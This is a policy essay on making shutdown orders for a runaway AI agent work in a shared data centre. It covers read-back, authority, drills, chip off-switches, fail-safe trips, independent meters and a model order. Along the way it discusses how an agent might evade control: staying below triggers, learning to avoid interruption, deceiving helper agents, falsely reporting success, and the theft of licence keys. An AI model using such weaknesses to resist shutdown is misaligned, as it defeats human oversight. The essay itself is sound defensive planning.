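Officials may forget to specify the end state because stopping sounds like a single act. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to rest and then cutting the power, and bringing it to rest with the power still on. Perez points out that an abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Halting an AI agent halfway through updating a hospital's records could corrupt them.

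An incomplete order can do serious harm. In one hospital, a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive after an incomplete spoken order. The mistake prompted a study of trauma teams, *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*.

Putting a shutdown order in writing should help. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* cites an analysis of malpractice claims in which about 85% of the harmful communication failures were spoken and 4% were written. But surgical teams communicate mostly by talking, so spoken failures would be more common even if writing were no safer.

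A precise order takes time to write, and it can be wrong about where the agent is running. If the agent also runs in rack 30, a technician who follows the example order exactly will leave it running there. The order should therefore state its purpose in one sentence and ask staff to report any other machines they know of that run the agent.

### Repeating the order back

Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, American grid operators who receive a spoken instruction have to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word. The person who gave the instruction then confirms the answer or gives the instruction again. If no answer comes, that person has to try something else.

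The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the grid's reliability rules, approved this standard in an April 2015 order. Operators must use read-back without exception in an emergency, while enforcement is more flexible at other times (FERC 2015). The rule responds to investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, who recommended tighter communication during emergencies.

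Orders can lose detail as they pass from person to person. Read-back, in which the recipient repeats the order to the person who gave it, helps catch the resulting mistakes. Suppose a technician is told to "isolate rack 14", meaning that she should unplug its network cables. If she answers "I'm switching off rack 14", the person who gave the order knows at once that she has misunderstood. Repeating the order in her own words is more useful here than reciting it, because she could recite it perfectly and still switch off the rack.

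The evidence that reading instructions back works is suggestive but not conclusive. Pilots routinely read back instructions from air traffic controllers, and a 1994 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found communication errors in fewer than 1% of 8,444 messages from control towers, but it had no comparison group of pilots who didn't read instructions back. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* reports that resuscitation teams that confirm messages work faster, but this may be because well-run teams do both.

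People also skip the read-back under pressure. The trauma teams confirmed 111 of 151 medication orders and only 13 of 21 orders for blood. Even a completed read-back can fail if nobody listens to it. A later study of incident reports for the FAA describes pilots repeating instructions wrongly and controllers failing to correct them.

The main drawback of having to repeat an order is that it takes a few seconds. In comments that NERC (2013) collected on a draft of the rule, one respondent objected that the repetition could make a tense situation worse. That may be true when a power line is about to fail, but a data centre technician who has half an hour to disconnect six racks can spare twenty seconds.

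An impostor can say "correct" to a read-back as easily as a real official can, so read-back doesn't verify who gave the order. SnoPUD's *Communications*, the switching rules of a utility in Washington State, requires both people to identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are speaking to. A data centre could verify an official's identity by calling back on a number it already has.

Staff also need a second channel in case an agent has broken into the company's email or telephones. The grid rules require the main operators to test their backup channel every month. A backup telephone costs little, but somebody has to keep the list of numbers up to date and out of the agent's reach.

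### Authority, liability and money

Agreeing in advance who may order a stop prevents arguments like the one that delayed the June order. American stock exchanges have done this since the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. In March 2020 the 7% rule halted trading four times, and nobody had to debate the exchanges' authority to do so.

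A badly chosen trigger can cause the trouble it is supposed to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that paused trading at 5% and closed the markets at 7%. It closed them early on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt. Regulators then suspended the rule.

A share index is also much easier to measure than a loss of control over an AI system, and an AI agent that knows the trigger could stay just below it. So it is easier to agree beforehand on who decides than on exactly when to shut the system down. For a data centre, the agreement could name an official, a deputy, a company officer for each shift, and a technician who may act if the officer doesn't answer within ten minutes.

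Legal protection for honest mistakes addresses the fear of blame. In the simple model of an engineer's choice, it meant she could be less sure before stopping an agent. The US Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, already protects companies from damages for complying with its orders. NRG Energy's request for written assurance in January 2026 suggests that companies care about such protection, but it doesn't show that protection makes their staff act sooner.

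If nobody is liable when a hospital or shop is wrongly disconnected, its customers bear the loss, and technicians have less reason to check the rack number. A sensible rule would excuse reasonable mistakes but not recklessness, and would have the government compensate the people harmed.

Compensating the company could reduce stalling over money. Governments commonly pay farmers for animals they order killed during an outbreak, partly so that farmers will report disease instead of hiding it. But payments can make people careless. In December 2024 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring some poultry farms to pass a biosecurity audit before they could claim compensation for another outbreak of bird flu.

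An AI company that let its own agent get out of control has a weaker claim to compensation than the owner of the building or its other customers. The government could pay these bystanders in every case and the AI company only if a court finds the order unjustified. Under the earlier revenue assumptions, an 18-day shutdown of a model that earns 30% of a large company's revenue would cost the company about $370 million. An official whose agency might have to pay that much may hesitate even over a justified order.

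### Who may stop a refinery

On 6 August 2012 a pipe began leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers removed insulation from it while the unit kept running, and the pipe ruptured and caught fire. The smoke led 15,000 residents to seek medical treatment, according to United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers*.

Chevron already had a policy that let anyone stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some workers recommended shutting the unit down but nobody formally used the policy. One worker gave an opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another stopped arguing and explained, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

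Workers at the refinery had used the policy successfully for smaller problems, such as bad weather or missing protective equipment, but stopping a whole unit meant contradicting a group of colleagues and managers during an emergency. The Board also cites a survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who said they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw.

California's refinery safety rule, published by the state's Department of Industrial Relations, took effect in October 2017. It allows every worker, including a contractor's, to refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm. Workers may also recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, but the operator has the authority to order one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* shows that the Board had wanted to go further and let workers stop unsafe work until the employer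 resolved the problem or the regulator intervened.

The refinery has to record each recommendation and each shutdown. An operator may still ignore a worthwhile warning, but will know that an investigator could later read the record. Workers can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days.

The rule also changes the default response to a leak. The employer must isolate the leaking equipment, shut the process down, or handle the leak under predefined conditions that are at least as safe. A manager who wants to keep the process running therefore needs a justification prepared in advance. This follows the Board's advice to rely less on individual courage and more on criteria that staff can check.

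Airlines have clear criteria for abandoning a landing, but crews abandon only 3% of unstable approaches. A company that sets clear criteria for shutting down an AI therefore also has to check afterwards whether staff followed them, and ask why if they didn't.

There is some evidence that the California rule as a whole helped. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports "significant improvements in safety performance" but adds that serious upsets continue. It doesn't separate the effect of the stop-work provisions from the effects of many other changes, such as better pipe inspections. According to the union, the state also sought more than $100,000 in fines over alleged violations at four refineries.

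The oil industry sued, and Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* reports that the resulting settlement would limit workers' influence over changes to the refining process. The amendments the state proposed in November 2025 do not change the stop-work provisions.

An AI company could copy this structure by letting any engineer or contractor recommend a stop and giving the engineer on call the power to order one. It should expect more false alarms. Its engineers may also be less willing to call for a stop than refinery workers standing next to a leaking pipe, because the engineers may never meet anyone their agent has harmed.

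### Drills that staff don't expect

Drills reveal faults that don't show up in a written procedure, such as an outdated rack map or a night shift without keys, but those faults still have to be fixed afterward. Surprise drills are a better test, because staff can prepare for a drill they know about. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

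Technology companies already interrupt their own systems on purpose. Netflix developed a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random, so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. This is good preparation for a wrongful stop, but managers learn less from it about whether a technician would obey an official's shutdown order in the middle of the night.

Staff can mistake a surprise drill for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill with a recording that included the words "this is not a drill". An employee believed it and sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. A surprise drill at a data centre therefore needs an observer on site who knows about it and can end it.

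Four surprise drills a year would give each of four shift teams about one. Each drill should cover every step from the official's call to unplugging the last cable, and should use machines carrying realistic traffic. The company could run a harmless stand-in program on those machines to avoid interrupting customers.

Using a stand-in for drills also avoids repeatedly interrupting the real system. Perez describes research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning systems, when repeatedly interrupted, can learn to avoid or seek interruptions. An agent doesn't necessarily learn from each stop, but its developer could train a later version on records of the drills. Keeping those records out of the training data would be an easy precaution.

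### Several ways to stop, and a separate meter

Perez proposes a legal duty to preserve every point at which someone could stop an agent. In a data centre, staff could end its jobs, disconnect the network or cut the power at the breakers. If each method works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.9% of the time. That figure could be much lower if one stolen password can disable all three.

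Backup methods also deteriorate when nobody uses them. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires grid operators to test the redundant data links in their main control centres at least every 90 days, and to begin restoring them within two hours if the test fails. AI companies could adopt the same routine for their breakers and network cut-offs. The tests would have to interrupt some real work, so companies would probably be tempted to use an idle server instead.

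An outside meter can catch false reports of success, as in the example of the forty sites. Engineers should place it between the batteries and the racks, so that switching to generators doesn't change the reading. China's reported air pollution rose after it automated its monitoring, which suggests that independent measurement matters.

A power meter can miss a small agent running on a few chips, because idle servers also draw electricity. A monitor on the building's network connections could show whether the agent is still sending anything out, though not whether it is running. Both devices would reveal something about customers' business, so owners will want limits on who sees the data.

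### Terms for switching back on

Staff may resist a stop because they fear it will never end, or because, like Anthropic in June, they don't know exactly what they have to fix. Written terms for restarting would address both problems.

After an unplanned shutdown, California's refinery rule requires the employer to confirm that the equipment is in order, effective procedures are in place and affected workers have completed their training. A worker from the unit must take part in the review.

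For an AI agent, the order could require engineers to find the cause, revoke the agent's credentials and search for copies of it, and require the agent to pass a test run by someone outside the company. The order should name the person who decides whether the agent can restart and set a date for that person to review the evidence. A fixed review date with no automatic restart is safer than an automatic expiry date, which would stop officials from forgetting the case but could let a dangerous system restart because an official was late with the paperwork.

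A company may focus on passing the listed tests and neglect a danger nobody listed. The official should therefore be able to add a condition if new evidence appears, but should have to give written reasons. Without that requirement, the company will have little reason to trust the original terms.

### Letting equipment do the stopping

Automation could remove several people from the chain. Chemical plants already rely on automatic shutdowns, which engineers call trips. In a simple trip, a continuous electrical signal holds a fuel valve open against a spring. If the pressure gets too high, the signal stops and the spring closes the valve. The valve also closes if the wire breaks or the power fails, so most faults leave the plant in its safe state.

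Data centres are built to keep running when something fails. A fail-safe AI system would instead need continuing permission to run, and would stop when that permission ran out.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building this into AI chips. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would control simple but essential operations, such as directing data to the right place. Each circuit would work as follows:

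1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser returns a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the licence and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit blocks further operations when none remains.

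The authoriser can switch off the chip by declining to issue another licence, without having to find the chip or send it a signal. That would work even on a smuggled chip with no internet connection, as long as the owner couldn't defeat the circuits. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

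Chip licences that must be renewed are poorly suited to an emergency that requires an immediate shutdown. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. If licences lasted three days and officials stopped renewing them at a random moment, a busy chip would keep running for another day and a half on average. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but make an accidental shutdown more likely.

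The keys that sign licences would also become a target. A thief could authorise unlimited use, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. Requiring more approvals makes theft harder but also lets more people block legitimate work.

Chips with these circuits would take years to design and even longer to replace existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had proposed a quicker version in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It might have been ready within a year on chips with common security features, but an attacker would have had fewer points to defeat.

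Even special security hardware has a poor record against determined attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an expert who said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device that protects cryptographic keys) they had obtained. Petrie's thousands of separate circuits are meant to address this problem, but nobody has shown that they would withstand similar attacks in a working AI chip.

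### The people behind the automatic stop

Even a perfect off-switch would leave people with discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, explains why, using the example of Dutch agencies that had automated decisions about student grants and traffic fines. Officials who once judged individual cases lost most of their discretion to the people who turned the law into software.

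With an automatic AI shutdown, engineers would decide months beforehand what counts as dangerous. A mistake in their rule would affect every case, whereas a tired technician's mistake affects only one. But the engineers would have time to consult lawyers and test the rule, and outsiders could examine it before anyone relied on it.

The people who maintain the equipment have discretion too. In December 2005 a fuel tank at the Buncefield depot near London overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than forty people. A backup switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full. British regulators found that it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The staff hadn't understood what the padlock was for.

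People sometimes switch off a safeguard because it is a nuisance. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically, because managers didn't want false alarms waking people at night. An AI company's engineers could likewise disable an automatic shutdown that keeps interrupting service to their best customers. Every bypass should require a second person's approval, a written reason and an expiry time.

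A stop should also not depend on AI agents that help run the facility. The agent that staff want to stop might deceive those agents, share their faults or have access to the same accounts. And if officials order a company to halt a model that runs its shutdown tools, halting the model could disable the tools before they finish.

Perez similarly argues for external layers that work without the agent's cooperation, and for fallbacks that don't use AI. AI tools can still help by finding suspicious activity or drafting a list of racks. But staff need an independent list, a way to disconnect the machines by hand and enough practice to do it, which means paying people to keep up skills they may rarely use.

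### Faster stops, more switches and heavier fines

Making stops easier usually leads to more wrongful stops. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, ten of them dangerous, and a monitoring tool misses 5% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the average results of combining several such tools in different ways, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| When the company stops an agent | Dangerous agents missed | Harmless agents stopped |
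|---|---|---|
| Its only tool flags the agent | 0.5 | 500 |
| Either of two tools flags it | 0.03 | 974 |
| Both of two tools flag it | 1 | 25 |
| At least two of three tools flag it | 0.07 | 72 |

Process plants often use a two-out-of-three rule, which triggers a stop when at least two of three tools call for one, because it reduces both unnecessary stops and missed ones. It costs more, and it helps much less if all three tools read the same falsified log. The best rule also depends on what a stop does. It may be acceptable to pause 974 harmless agents for a minute, but not to cut power to the hospitals that use them.

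Each extra switch gives attackers another target. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of gaining control of a given switch, they have about a 5% chance of gaining control of at least one of five independent switches. Requiring two people to approve each use would reduce this danger but slow every genuine stop. Companies could reserve that requirement for drastic actions, such as cutting power to the whole building, and let one person pause a single agent.

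Heavy penalties may speed up compliance but discourage people from admitting failure. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, of the country's air traffic service, wrote that it received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase presumably came mostly from controllers being more willing to report mistakes.

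An official could apply this to shutdown orders by penalizing a false report much more heavily than a late stop. A company that promptly admits it missed the deadline would pay little or nothing, while one that knowingly claims a shutdown succeeded when it did not would pay the full fine. Companies might then keep missing deadlines and admitting it, so repeated failures should still carry a penalty.

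### A model order for one data centre

The model order below is for an AI agent attacking outside computers from a shared building. "Tested" means other industries already use something similar, though the evidence that it works varies. "Untested" means there is no close precedent.

| Line of the order | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Call me back on the number in your emergency file before you act. | An impostor stops the wrong system | Tested: utilities |
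| Stop the agent that customer 4417 runs in racks 14 to 19. | Staff disconnect another customer | Tested: power grids |
| The aim is to cut it off from all outside computers. Tell me about any others it uses. | Staff follow the list but miss a machine | Tested: military orders |
| Unplug every network cable, including those for remote management. Leave the power on. | The agent keeps a connection, or staff erase evidence | Tested: machinery standards |
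| Finish by 10 p.m. If you can't, call at once and do what you can. | Silent delay | Tested: power grids |
| Repeat this order to me in your own words. | Misunderstanding | Tested: power grids, aviation |
| If this would endanger a life, tell me before you act. If you refuse, say so. | A preventable death or a hidden refusal | Tested: refineries, power grids |
| Your company's lawyer has already approved this form. The law protects honest mistakes. | A legal argument in the middle of the night | Untested in this form |
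| The government will compensate the building's owner and its other customers. | Stalling over money | Tested: animal disease control |
| Report what you unplugged. An outside monitor will check the traffic. | A false or mistaken "done" | Tested: pollution monitoring |
| Reconnect only when I confirm in writing. I will review the attached restart terms within 72 hours. | A quiet restart, or a stop with no end | Tested in part: refineries |

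The building's owner and the agency would rehearse the order four times a year.

| Line of the drill | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agency calls without warning, on a different shift each time. | Only the day shift knows what to do | Tested: airport security |
| An observer on site knows it is a drill and can end it. | Staff take real emergency action by mistake | Tested: emergency exercises |
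| A harmless program on the target racks keeps sending signals out of the building. | Staff pass by unplugging an idle server | Untested |
| Staff work without AI tools, from a printed map. | The stop depends on the system it is supposed to stop | Untested |
| Once a year, the caller is an impostor or names the wrong rack. | Staff obey without checking | Tested: fake phishing emails |
| An inspector times the drill from the first call to the last signal. Nobody is punished for a slow result that they report honestly. | Staff hide problems to look good | Tested in part: aviation |
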